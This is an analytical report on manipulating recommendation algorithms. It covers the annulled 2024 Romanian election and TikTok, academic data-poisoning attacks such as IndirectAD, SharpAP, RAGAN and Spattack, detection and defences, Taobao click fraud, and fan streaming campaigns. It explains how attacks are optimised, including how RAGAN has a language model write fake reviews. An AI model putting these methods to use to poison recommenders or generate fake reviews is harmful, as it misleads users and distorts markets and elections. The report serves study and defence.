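VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, notes that neither the court nor the intelligence service examined how the operation had affected TikTok's algorithm or the voting. It found no strong argument that the social media campaign alone had decided the first round. The Turkish case is a reason for caution, since a typical fake trend there prompted only about one extra tweet a minute, and changing a vote is presumably harder. But Georgescu only had to finish ahead of the third-placed candidate to reach the run-off, so even a modest effect might have mattered if the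 margin was small.

### The annulment and its critics

According to VSquare, the court relied on the principle that candidates must compete on equal terms, and found that violations of electoral law had distorted the process at every stage. It did not try to show that TikTok had changed the result. The principle is reasonable, because proof that illegal spending changed votes hardly ever exists, and judges who needed it could almost never act. The candidate declared no spending while someone paid his promoters $381,000, a discrepancy he should at least have to explain.

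Critics of the annulment nevertheless have a strong case. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the declassified documents contained no sign of foreign funding and very few concrete facts: about 100 paid influencers whose hashtags did not name Georgescu, 797 old accounts, a Telegram group with 1,088 members, and the $381,000. It calls Telegram groups of this kind standard in political campaigns. This list leaves out some of what TikTok told the authorities, such as the accounts that existed only to promote Georgescu. But the critics are right that the documents did not establish that Russia had run the TikTok campaign, which is how many people understood the case. (The documents also covered hacking by a state actor, but that would not affect what TikTok recommends.)

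The House Judiciary Committee adds that Romanian officials interfered with political speech. They told TikTok that "all materials containing Calin Georgescu images must be removed", and TikTok refused to take down posts by private citizens. The committee's report is an openly partisan attack on European regulation, but the demand it quotes was excessive. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, replied that the report's account of the election only partly reflected the response of one private company (Năstase 2026, *Nicusor Dan*). TikTok had an interest in playing down manipulation on its service.

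The annulment cancelled every vote, including those of the large majority who had not voted for Georgescu, and the authorities later barred him from the rerun. The public evidence was thin for such a serious step. Romania could have strengthened its case by publishing the list of 25,000 accounts, or at least by letting independent researchers examine it.

### The European Commission's investigation

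The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough to prevent coordinated or automated manipulation of its recommendations, how it handled political advertising and paid political content, and whether it took proper account of Romania's language and circumstances.

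The law sets no deadline for the investigation, and in January 2026 the Commission was still "collecting facts and data from all parties involved". Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its reaction "unacceptably slow".

In October 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the investigation was still under way and officials were still requesting information from TikTok, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* covers Regnier's remarks as if the investigation were new, but it dates from 2024.

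Regnier also said that every later election in Europe was now contributing evidence, and there is probably a lot of it. In the five weeks before Romania's rerun, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties.

The Commission could fine TikTok without finding that anyone manipulated the 2024 result, because the law concerns how well a platform manages risks. But the Commission can request access to TikTok's algorithms, so it is better placed than the Romanian court was to find out whether the coordinated accounts changed what people saw.

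## Fabricated users in recommender-system experiments, 2004 to 2026

Academic researchers can measure how fake profiles change recommendations by training a recommender on a stored dataset of ratings or clicks, training it again with fake profiles added, and comparing what real users would see each time. Outsiders can't make this comparison on TikTok because they can't see what it would have recommended without the suspicious accounts. Researchers often call an attack with many fake profiles a shilling attack.

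These experiments can isolate what the fake profiles changed. But they use small, old datasets and fairly simple models, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a service with 100 million users.

### How a few fake profiles lift an item

Most of the experiments attack collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from other people's behaviour and needs no information about the items. The oldest form predicts what a user such as Ann will like by finding users whose ratings resemble hers and combining their ratings. The table shows invented ratings out of 5.

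| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used this formula to predict a user's rating:

prediction = Ann's average + Σ w(r − m) / Σ w

The sums cover the users most similar to Ann who have rated the target film. For each of these users, r is their rating of the film, m is their average rating, and w is their similarity to Ann, measured by the correlation between their ratings and hers.

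Ann's average is 3. Ben and Cara each have a similarity of 0.95 to her. Dan's tastes are the exact opposite of Ann's, so the system ignores him. Ben rated the target film 2 points below his average and Cara rated it exactly at hers, so the prediction for Ann is

3 + (0.95 × (−2) + 0.95 × 0) / (0.95 + 0.95) = 2

Now suppose a manipulator adds three fake users. Each gives films A to D their average ratings, rounded to 4, 4, 3 and 3, and gives the target film a 5. Each fake user also has a similarity of 0.95 to Ann, and rates the target 1.2 points above their own average of 3.8. All the similarities are equal, so they cancel out, and the prediction becomes

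3 + (−2 + 0 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2) / 5 = 3.32

If the other films Ann hasn't seen score about 3, the target film is now at the top of her list. The manipulator didn't need to know anything about Ann, because her tastes are close enough to the average.

### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

Lam and Riedl belonged to the research group that runs MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and they tested the attack on about a million ratings from 7,463 of its users. They picked 22 target films, from obscure to very popular, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Each fake user rated every film on the site and gave the targets 5 stars.

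They filled in the other ratings in two ways. A random profile has ratings scattered around 3.6, the average for the whole site. An average profile has ratings scattered around each film's own average, which many sites display. The table gives the number of target films among the top 40 recommendations for a typical user. (Half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens went no further than 40 films.)

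| Recommender | No fake users | 100 random profiles | 100 average profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares users | 0.57 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Compares items | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Even 25 average profiles, a third of 1% of the user base, raised the figure for the first recommender from 0.57 to 7.9. That recommender based each prediction on at most 20 similar users, so 25 fake users could fill all of those places.

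The recommender that compares items was much harder to manipulate. To predict Ann's rating for the target, it finds similar films she has already rated and averages her ratings for them. Fake users can change which films count as similar, but not how Ann rated them. In one test, however, the method recommended the target films about four times as often after 100 random profiles gave them the lowest possible rating, and Lam and Riedl were not sure why.

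Later researchers added the bandwagon profile, in which each fake user rates some extremely popular items. The profile overlaps with those of many real users, and the manipulator doesn't have to look up average ratings. Such profiles have little effect on newer recommenders. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version with 10% popular items and 90% random ones in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, using a matrix factorisation model trained on MovieLens data. When fake users made up 1% of the user base, the share of real users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20 rose only from 6.14% to 6.30%.

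### Choosing the profiles by optimisation

Random, average and bandwagon profiles all follow simple rules that ignore how a particular recommender learns. Researchers now usually treat the choice of profiles as an optimisation problem with two levels. In simplified notation, Xie and colleagues write it as

choose F to minimise A(θ*, R)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ, R + F)

The symbols have the following meanings:

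- R is the table of real behaviour. It has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the user clicked or bought the item.
- F is the same kind of table for the fake users, and R + F is the two tables stacked together.
- θ is all the numbers inside the recommender, such as the lists of numbers that matrix factorisation assigns to users and items.
- L is the training loss, which measures how badly the recommender's predictions fit the table. Training finds the θ with the smallest loss, and θ* is the result.
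- A is the attack loss, which falls as the target item climbs in real users' rankings.

The manipulator also has a budget, which limits the number of fake users to a set share of the real ones and caps how many items each fake user can interact with.

For a single target item t, Xie and colleagues' attack loss is

A = −Σ log( e^s(u,t) / Σ e^s(u,v) )

s(u,t) is the recommender's score for item t and user u. The outer sum covers all real users, and the inner sum covers all items v. The fraction is close to 1 when the target's score is far above every other item's. A user adds 0.69 to the loss if the fraction is 0.5 and 6.9 if it is 0.001.

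At the lower level of the problem, the service trains its model, and at the upper level, the manipulator chooses the fake data. The problem is hard because every change to F produces a different trained model, and there are too many possible profiles to try them all. Researchers therefore train a stand-in model on the real and fake data, calculate which small changes to the fake profiles would reduce A the most, make those changes, and train again.

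*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* applied this approach in 2018 to systems that treat users and items as points in a network and recommend the items that a random walk from the user reaches most often. With fake users at 1% of the user base, the attack could make the system recommend an unpopular item to about 580 times as many people, a multiple that is only possible because hardly anyone saw the item before. In one comparison, the attack got an unpopular item into 0.4% of users' lists, compared with 0.0% for a co-visitation attack.

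### IndirectAD and the bridge item

It is difficult to promote a target item to people who have shown no interest in anything like it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, get around this with a second "bridge" item that is easier to promote to the same people. They try one round of promotion for each candidate on a stand-in model and select the one for which this works best. The fake users then interact with both the bridge and the target, so the recommender learns to suggest the bridge to the chosen people and to associate the target with it.

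Mao and colleagues used four datasets, covering Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, films from MovieLens and games from the online shop Steam. Each had between 6,040 and 31,971 users. They let the attacker see half of each dataset, then tested the fake profiles on three kinds of recommender trained on the full dataset. They usually aimed the attack at a group of users with similar tastes.

In a test of a matrix factorisation model on Amazon book data, nobody in the chosen group originally had the target book in their top 20 recommendations. Adding fake users equal to 0.05% of the user base put it in the top 20 for 0.38% of the group, and adding 0.1% put it there for 1.14%. An older attack with the same number of fake users had no effect at either level.

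These results are impressive for so few fake users, but the absolute numbers are tiny. The percentages of fake users refer to the half of the data the attacker could see, so 0.05% meant five fake users. All the main results for this group are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests 0.38% was four successes out of 1,050 chances. The effect also shrank when the attack aimed at a random third of users instead of people with shared tastes. With 0.05% fake users, only 0.01% of the random group had the book in their top 20.

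### Attacking an unknown model

Manipulators rarely know what model a service uses, and profiles tuned to one model tend to work less well on others. Xie and colleagues' method, SharpAP, tries to make them more robust. Before each adjustment to the fake profiles, it shifts the stand-in model's numbers slightly in whatever direction hurts the attack most, and then improves the profiles against this shifted model:

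choose F to minimise the largest value of A(θ* + d, R) for any shift d no longer than ε

ε is a small number that limits the size of the shift. If the profiles still work after the worst small shift, the reasoning goes, they are more likely to work on a different model.

Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to several existing attacks. The table shows results for one of them, RevAdv, on MovieLens data with 6,014 real users and about 60 fake ones. Each figure is the share of real users whose top 20 recommendations included at least one of the five target films.

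| Recommender | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRMF (also the stand-in) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

SharpAP added little on the type of model that the profiles were tuned to, and more on BPR and LightGCN, as intended. The gains were much smaller on a larger dataset of Amazon books with 52,643 users, where 526 fake users raised exposure on WRMF from 0.162% to 0.193%, or about 17 more people. The best combination of attacks in that test reached about 26 additional people, or roughly one for every 20 fake accounts.

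Xie and colleagues also argue mathematically that SharpAP should carry over to other models, but their argument rests on the doubtful assumption that the unknown model's numbers are close to those of the stand-in. In matrix factorisation, for example, applying the same rotation to every user's and item's list of numbers leaves their inner products, and so every recommendation, unchanged. Two models can therefore behave identically and have very different numbers inside, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof that SharpAP carries over.

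### Fake users who write reviews

Some recommenders also use customers' reviews. Attackers now use language models to write more convincing fake ones, according to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined generated reviews with fake ratings in an attack called RAGAN. One part of RAGAN chooses the ratings and has Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write a review to match each, using real reviews as examples. A stand-in recommender scores how well the fake profiles promote the target, and a detector scores how real they look. RAGAN adjusts the profiles to improve both scores.

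RAGAN had a large effect on DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses review text. On Amazon musical-instrument data with 1,429 users, DeepCoNN recommended the target item to nobody before the attack. Adding fake users equal to 0.5% of the user base, or about seven accounts, put the item in the top ten for 33.2% of real users, and raising the share to 3% put it there for 56.2%. On a sample of Yelp reviews, the same shares of fake users put the target in the top ten for 8.4% and 26.0% of real users.

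RAGAN also beat ten other attacks on three recommenders that use only ratings. On one of them, WRMF, adding 3% fake users put the target in the top ten for 63.1% of users in the musical instruments data, compared with 55.3% for the next best attack and 26.5% for random profiles. Yang and colleagues credit the better reviews, but these recommenders don't use review text, so the reviews can only have helped indirectly, by making RAGAN's ratings more effective.

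The musical instruments dataset is also a very easy target because it has only 900 items. A list of ten covers 1.1% of the catalogue, compared with 0.0001% in a shop with 10 million products.

### Malicious updates to a federated recommender

In a federated recommender, users' clicks stay on their own devices. Each device trains a copy of the model and sends the service only its changes to the model's numbers, and the service combines those from many devices. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which fake users send false changes instead of planting false clicks. This gives the manipulator more power per account, because a fake user can click an item only so many times, while a false change can be much larger than any that ordinary behaviour would produce.

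Spattack aims to promote an item only to people who have interacted with every item in a chosen set. A seller of health supplements, for example, might choose medicines and walking sticks to reach older people. The malicious devices invent typical members of this group and typical outsiders, then send changes that raise the target item for the members and lower it for the outsiders.

Yan and colleagues tested this on two MovieLens datasets and one from Steam, with malicious accounts making up 0.1% or 0.2% of users. In all three, the target items reached the top five for everyone in the chosen group and for between 3.8% and 6.3% of other users. The accuracy of ordinary recommendations hardly changed.

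The attack was less selective than these percentages suggest, because the chosen groups were small. Many of the results for the smallest dataset (943 users) are multiples of one seventh, so the group there may have had seven members. If so, Spattack reached all seven and about 59 people outside the group. When Yan and colleagues counted the top ten instead of the top five, Spattack reached 38% of outsiders in that dataset and 58% in the Steam data.

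### How many accounts that would take

The table shows the shares of fake users as numbers of accounts on a service with 100 million users. The last column shows the share of the intended audience who had a target item in their top recommendations before and after the attack.

| Experiment | Fake users | Share of users | Accounts per 100 million users | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IndirectAD, Amazon books | 5 | 0.05% | 50,000 | 0% to 0.38% (top 20) |
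| IndirectAD, Amazon books | 10 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0% to 1.14% (top 20) |
| Spattack, larger MovieLens dataset | 6 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100% after the attack (top 5) |
| RAGAN, musical instruments, DeepCoNN | 7 | 0.5% | 500,000 | 0% to 33.2% (top 10) |
| RevAdv with SharpAP, MovieLens, LightGCN | 60 | 1% | 1 million | 4.17% to 6.42% (top 20) |
| RAGAN, musical instruments, DeepCoNN | 43 | 3% | 3 million | 0% to 56.2% (top 10) |

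A network of 50,000 accounts is large, but the sellers of fake Twitter trends in Turkey used more than twice as many. Three million accounts for a single product seems out of reach for almost anyone.

But the number of fake accounts an attack needs may depend more on the strength of the direct competitors than on how many people use the site, as with co-visitation attacks. Multiplying by the size of the service may therefore be the wrong way to estimate it. Someone promoting a banjo tuner has to outweigh the genuine behaviour of people who buy banjo accessories, even if the shop has millions of other customers, and a few hundred accounts might be enough for that.

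A bigger catalogue, however, makes the task harder because more items compete for the same 10 or 20 places. Xie and colleagues found that adding fake users helped less on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, than on MovieLens, and suggested that this was because Gowalla had more items (14,007, compared with 3,232). No experiment here scales both the users and the catalogue to the size of a large service, so the figures in the table are rough guides at best.

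### Detecting fake users

A service can't rely on a drop in accuracy to detect fabricated users. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, the average error in predicted ratings never rose by more than 0.023 stars, even when the target films had flooded people's recommendation lists.

The service has to look for the fake users themselves. Researchers in the 2018 study of graph-based systems trained a detector on examples of real and fake ratings. It wrongly flagged a small fraction of real users and missed 20 to 50% of the fake ones, and the attack still worked after the service removed all the flagged users. This test was fairly favourable to the detector because it had examples of fake users to learn from.

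In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues describe a newer class of attacks that avoid detection by staying small, imitating real users and relying on less information about the system. Mao and colleagues measured how much reach one attack, IndirectAD, loses when it is made harder to detect. They used a detector that looks for unusual combinations of items, and scored it by the chance that it rates a random fake user as more suspicious than a random real one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With fake users at 0.1%, the detector scored 0.72 and the attack reached 0.74% of the people it was aimed at. When Mao and colleagues weakened the link between the bridge and the target, the detector's score fell to 0.61 and the attack's reach fell to 0.40%.

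They also tried an established detector, which never scored above 0.22. That is much worse than guessing, which means the detector usually rated the fake users as less suspicious than real ones. They took the low score as a sign that the detector could not spot the fake users, but a service that knew the ratings were backwards could reverse them and score at least 0.78. The service might not know this, though, and the reversed detector could fail on other attacks.

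Small attacks are also hard to find because real users far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a service with 100 million users has 50,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of real users. It flags 40,000 fake users and almost a million real ones, so about 96% of the flagged accounts are genuine. Rather than ban so many real users, the service could give the flagged accounts' clicks less weight, which a genuine user would probably never notice.

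### Training a recommender to resist

A service can also make its model less sensitive to fake data without identifying the fake users. Xie and colleagues tested two defences of this kind, APT and PamaCF, against attacks on MovieLens data. They also tested PCA, a statistical method that finds and removes suspicious profiles. APT adds the defender's own fake users, chosen to make the model more robust. PamaCF changes the numbers that represent each user during training, by an amount that varies from user to user, so that the model learns to give stable predictions.

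The table shows the share of users with a target film in their top ten on LightGCN.

| Attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RevAdv | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

All three defences helped, but RevAdv with SharpAP still did better against the strongest defence than plain RevAdv did against none. One likely reason is that plain RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters, while those made with SharpAP are scattered among the real users. SharpAP and the defences were not designed with each other in mind, so a defence built specifically against SharpAP might do better.

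A simpler defense for federated recommenders is to take the median, instead of the average, of the changes that devices send for each number in the model, so that a few extreme values have no effect. This stopped Spattack completely on both MovieLens datasets but failed on the Steam data, where the target items still reached the top ten for everyone in the chosen group. It also made recommendations noticeably worse for everyone, because taking the median throws away most of what honest devices send. Yan and colleagues found that the defense stopped working once malicious accounts reached about 1% of users.

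### Why results may not carry over to live services

The stored datasets leave out many users and items with little activity. Mao and colleagues removed users and items with fewer than five interactions from most of their data, and Xie and colleagues removed Amazon users and books with fewer than ten. A live service has huge numbers of people who have clicked only once or twice, and many of the items that somebody would pay to promote are new or obscure. Such items are hard to push into many people's lists. In Xie and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, SharpAP raised the exposure of popular films on WRMF from 8.7% to 12.2%, while the exposure of unpopular films doubled but only from 0.26% to 0.53%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to unpopular items having so little data that the model tends to place them far from real users' tastes.

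The experimental recommenders are also much simpler than those of large services. They usually score every item with a single model that ignores when a click happened. A large service may combine several models, use the person's current activity, and apply separate rules to new or suspicious items. A fake profile that manipulates one part of such a system might not change the final list.

Researchers generally also give the attacker a lot of information. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can see all the real users' behaviour but not the model. Mao and colleagues let the attacker see half of the data, and RAGAN was only slightly less effective with half, falling from 63.1% to 57.8% on WRMF. But half is still far more than outsiders can normally get. Amazon has released large sets of reviews, and anyone can read reviews on its site, but outsiders can't see which products each customer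 looked at. Mao and colleagues expect their attack to weaken if the attacker has to use data from an unrelated service.

In these experiments, the researchers add finished profiles to a table and nobody checks the accounts. A real manipulator has to register each account, get past systems that look for bots, and build up a history at a believable pace. Mao and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial services. Account checks would do little against organised groups of real users, such as fans who coordinate their playlists, because their accounts are genuine.

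Most importantly, the experiments stop as soon as the recommender produces its new lists. On a live service, real people would then react to the target item, and the service would retrain on their behaviour. If they ignored the item, it would probably fall in the rankings, as the films that a telecommunications company artificially promoted in 2012 did. If they liked it, their clicks could keep it ranked highly after the fake users had gone. The experiments can't show which of these would happen, although a manipulator would care most about that.

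Some of these gaps make attacks look easier than they are, and others could make them look less damaging. The live tests on YouTube and other sites in 2017 and 2019 avoided many of these problems, but they tested planted visits that linked pairs of items, not optimised profiles like these.

### Hired clickers on Taobao

The best evidence about real attacks would come from the services, but according to Data Skeptic, they rarely publish data on attacks or detection for fear of helping attackers. The Chinese company Alibaba is a partial exception. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (2023), by Yu, Wang and colleagues, two of whom worked at Alibaba, says that the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack is common on the company's shopping site Taobao. In this attack, hired people click on a poor product together with popular ones. The attack is a crude version of IndirectAD's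 bridge, except that the popular products don't need promotion.

Yu and colleagues look for the attack in a network that links each customer to the products they clicked. They repeatedly remove customers with fewer than α links and products with fewer than β, until all that remain meet both limits. Suppose three hired clickers each open the same four products, three popular and one poor. Each clicker has four links and each product has at least three, so the whole group survives when α is 4 and β is 3, while a casual shopper with two clicks is removed.

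Keen genuine shoppers also remain, so this step isn't enough to identify fraud. The model records which customers and products remain at many limits, and combines this with details such as each customer's number of purchases. It also groups customers into communities, since hired clickers tend to work together, and learns from examples already labelled as fraud. On Taobao data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 13.83% higher than those of earlier methods.

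The model classifies individual clicks in this attack, not whole accounts. This makes sense for Taobao because a hired clicker may also be a real customer. Taobao can discard the paid clicks and keep the rest.

The Taobao work confirms that people plant clicks to manipulate a large recommender, often enough for Alibaba to invest in stopping them. It also suggests that they don't need the elaborate methods of the academic attacks, since hiring people to click is cheap and requires no stand-in model or stolen data. However, a detector can only learn from fraud that somebody has noticed, so manipulators who used carefully optimised profiles might be missing from the data.

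The Taobao research is less useful for judging how much effect the fake clicks had. *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* warns of great damage to shops' recommendations, but its experiments, like those of Yu and colleagues, test methods for detecting fake clicks. Alibaba could measure the damage by training its recommender with and without the clicks it has flagged.

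## Organised behaviour by real users, and where the rules draw the line

When fans agree to play or save the same song to change its ranking, their plays and saves are planted signals, even though they use their own accounts and usually like the artist, unlike the fake profiles in researchers' experiments or the hired clickers on Taobao. Researchers use the term algorithmic collective action for users coordinating the data they give a service to change what its algorithm does.

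### Adding one song to a few hundred playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated a group of fans who each add the same new song to one of their playlists and leave the rest unchanged, so that they would still enjoy the playlist. The researchers trained a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to recommend songs for continuing a playlist, using one million playlists that American Spotify users had created between 2010 and 2017. They randomly assigned between 10 and 20,000 of these playlists to the fans.

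The model learns which songs tend to follow a given sequence, so the new song's position in the playlist matters. In one strategy, each fan puts the new song straight after the rarest song in their playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appeared only once, so there is often no other data on what should follow them. Rare search queries, known as tail queries, are easy to manipulate for the same reason. Since hardly any other playlists contain the rare song, the model presumably also applies what it learned to playlists it treats as similar.

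Larger groups do better with a second strategy. They find the most common song in their playlists and put the new song just before it wherever it occurs, then do the same in the remaining playlists with the next most common song, and so on. The model tends to represent the sequences that lead up to a popular song in similar ways, so the placements reinforce each other.

The researchers measured success as

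amplification = share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song / share of training playlists the fans altered

An amplification of 1 means the model recommends the song only in proportion to the fans' effort. The table compares the rare-song strategy with putting the song in a random position. The last column is the amplification for the rare-song strategy multiplied by the share of playlists altered.

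| Playlists altered | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after rarest song | Test playlists for which the model recommends the song |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| About 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Amplification reached 25 with just 60 playlists, and the song got up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally rare in the data. Still, an amplification of 25 at that scale means the model recommended the song for only about 15 of the 10,000 test playlists. With the second strategy and 20,000 playlists, amplification was lower, at about 10, but the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of test playlists.

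The fans need to know which songs are rare, but only the service has the full figures, so the researchers used the play counts that Spotify displayed in 2024 instead. With these, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification possible with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half. The play counts were at least seven years newer than the playlists, so a real group with current figures might do better.

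### The cost to other listeners and songs

Every recommendation the new song gained replaced one for another song. To check whether listeners lost songs they would have wanted, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner hid the end of each test playlist and compared it with the recommendations. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, the new song displaced a wanted song in fewer than 15% of cases. Songs at all levels of popularity lost recommendations, and no particular artist lost many. The fans' own recommendations did not get worse.

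These losses are small, but the experiment had only one group promoting one song. If thousands of fan clubs did the same, their songs would compete for the same places, and artists without a fan club would probably lose the most. The researchers also didn't play the song to anyone, so it is unknown whether the new listeners would have liked it.

The method also doesn't require a group of fans. One person with 200 accounts could alter 200 playlists and get the same result. The researchers acknowledge this, and that popular artists could use the strategy to become even more dominant.

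### Groups that clash, and groups that help others

Later studies have examined several groups acting at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 10, 20 or 50 people changing their film ratings in MovieLens data. Two groups promoting films tended to help each other, but a group promoting films and one demoting them hindered each other, even when their members had very different tastes. The size of a group mattered more than how similar its members were.

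The researchers found that groups interfered with each other more in a model that sorts CVs by occupation. Groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could succeed only about 25% of the time when another group was active. This could happen by accident, because the model's software sometimes treated two groups' different marker characters as the same one. Real fan clubs could similarly undermine each other without knowing why.

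Groups may be able to predict some of their effect on a platform. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, developed ways for a group to estimate it before members take the risk of altering their data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups, each of which knows only part of what the others plan. Its results cover models that sort things into categories, so they don't directly apply to a music service.

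Organised users may also improve recommendations for other people. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, use the example of TikTok readers who deliberately engage with books by marginalised authors. They argue mathematically that a recommender with limited data may learn only the majority's tastes and then recommend popular items to everyone. If enough of the majority also engage with a niche item, the system can learn to recommend it to the minority who want it. If they engage with it too much, the system will treat them as part of the minority.

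They tested the idea by training a language model to recommend young-adult books, using data on 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. In each test, the model chose two books from four, two of which the reader had actually shelved. In 149 tests, the shelved books included one by one of ten niche authors. The model originally picked the niche book in 47 of these tests, fewer than it would have by guessing. After simulated readers of popular books each added one of the niche books and one older book by a niche author, the model picked the niche book in 145 of the 149.

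However, this required 80% of the readers of popular books to take part, far more than any real campaign is likely to get. Fedorova and colleagues expect that fewer would be enough, but did not test this. They also found almost no loss of accuracy for readers in general, but they counted a recommendation as at least partly correct if one of the two chosen books was right. Random guessing would meet that standard five times in six.

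### Listeners who know an algorithm is learning

In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 people had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Even more people seem to steer their own recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* by building a music player and analysing how 657 people used it.

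Each participant listened for two sessions of five minutes. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general public's tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. In fact the player chose all the songs at random, so differences in the songs could not explain differences in behaviour between the groups.

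People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more songs within five seconds. People told about listening time also rated fewer songs than those told nothing, even though the listening-time instructions did not mention ratings. This suggests that participants were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

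In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described trying to steer their recommendations on real services. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so the service would not recommend too many similar ones.

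A like is therefore often meant to influence the algorithm, not just to record enjoyment. This weakens the claim that fans corrupt otherwise pure data. But the listener who liked the Blink-182 song was mainly trying to change their own recommendations and would have to live with any bad results, whereas a fan club is trying to change everyone else's recommendations.

### The BTS streaming campaign of 2018

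In May 2018, the Korean pop group BTS reached number one on Billboard's American album chart with *Love Yourself: Tear*. BuzzFeed News' *Fans Are Spoofing Spotify With "Fake Plays," And That's A Problem* describes how American fans opened accounts on streaming services and gave the login details to fans in other countries, who played the music continuously and some of whom disguised their location. Fans also raised donations for premium accounts. One group claimed to have distributed more than 1,000 Spotify logins.

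Billboard counted about 1,250 plays on a paid service as one album sale. If 1,000 paid accounts each played three-and-a-half-minute songs nonstop for a week, and Spotify and Billboard accepted every play, the total would be 2.88 million plays, or about 2,300 album sales. Andrea Acosta, a scholar of digital media and long-standing K-pop fan, points out in Post45's *Bots and Binaries* (2023) that the band's chart success that year came mostly from physical album sales. The shared accounts may therefore have added little, though nobody outside the companies knows how many plays counted.

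Billboard declined to comment to BuzzFeed News, and Spotify did not answer questions about its safeguards. In February 2020, YouTube removed millions of views from a BTS video while fans were trying to break the site's record for views of a new video in 24 hours. It called the removal a standard precaution against bots. If some of those views came from devoted fans, as Acosta suggests, YouTube was judging viewers by their behaviour rather than by whether they were human.

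### Is it legitimate?

Defenders of organised action can point out that users have few other ways to influence these systems. A listener can like or skip a song but has no say in how the service uses that information. Recommendations are also very unequal. In the Deezer model that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested, 10% of artists received 80% of recommendations. This inequality is a good argument for helping an unknown singer, but it doesn't apply to BTS, who were already famous.

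Fans also use real accounts and take part voluntarily, but their plays do not always reflect separate decisions. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years following 43 organisers from 12 fan clubs in China. The organisers worked out how the algorithms behaved and how to respond, and ordinary fans carried out the tasks without a say in the strategy.

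A third argument is that platforms shape behaviour too, so there is no untouched public taste for fans to distort. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment with a platform's own campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and as an unintended result, the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. Record companies have also influenced charts for decades. Until 2020, Billboard counted albums that record companies bundled with concert tickets and merchandise. These examples show that fans are not uniquely to blame, but they do not excuse manipulation by fans.

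Critics object that a planted play is poor evidence of what anyone wants to hear. This is clearest when fans play a song with the sound off, as many in South Korea did. Such plays may mislead other people. A listener can skip a bad recommendation after a few seconds, but someone who reads in a chart that an album is America's favourite cannot easily check whether it is.

The hardest objection to answer is that the best-organised groups gain the most. In the playlist experiment, small groups got more recommendations per playlist than large ones, which favours obscure artists to some extent. But large groups still got more recommendations in total, and the most famous acts have the most fans to organise. If every artist's fans used the strategy, recommendations could easily become more unequal.

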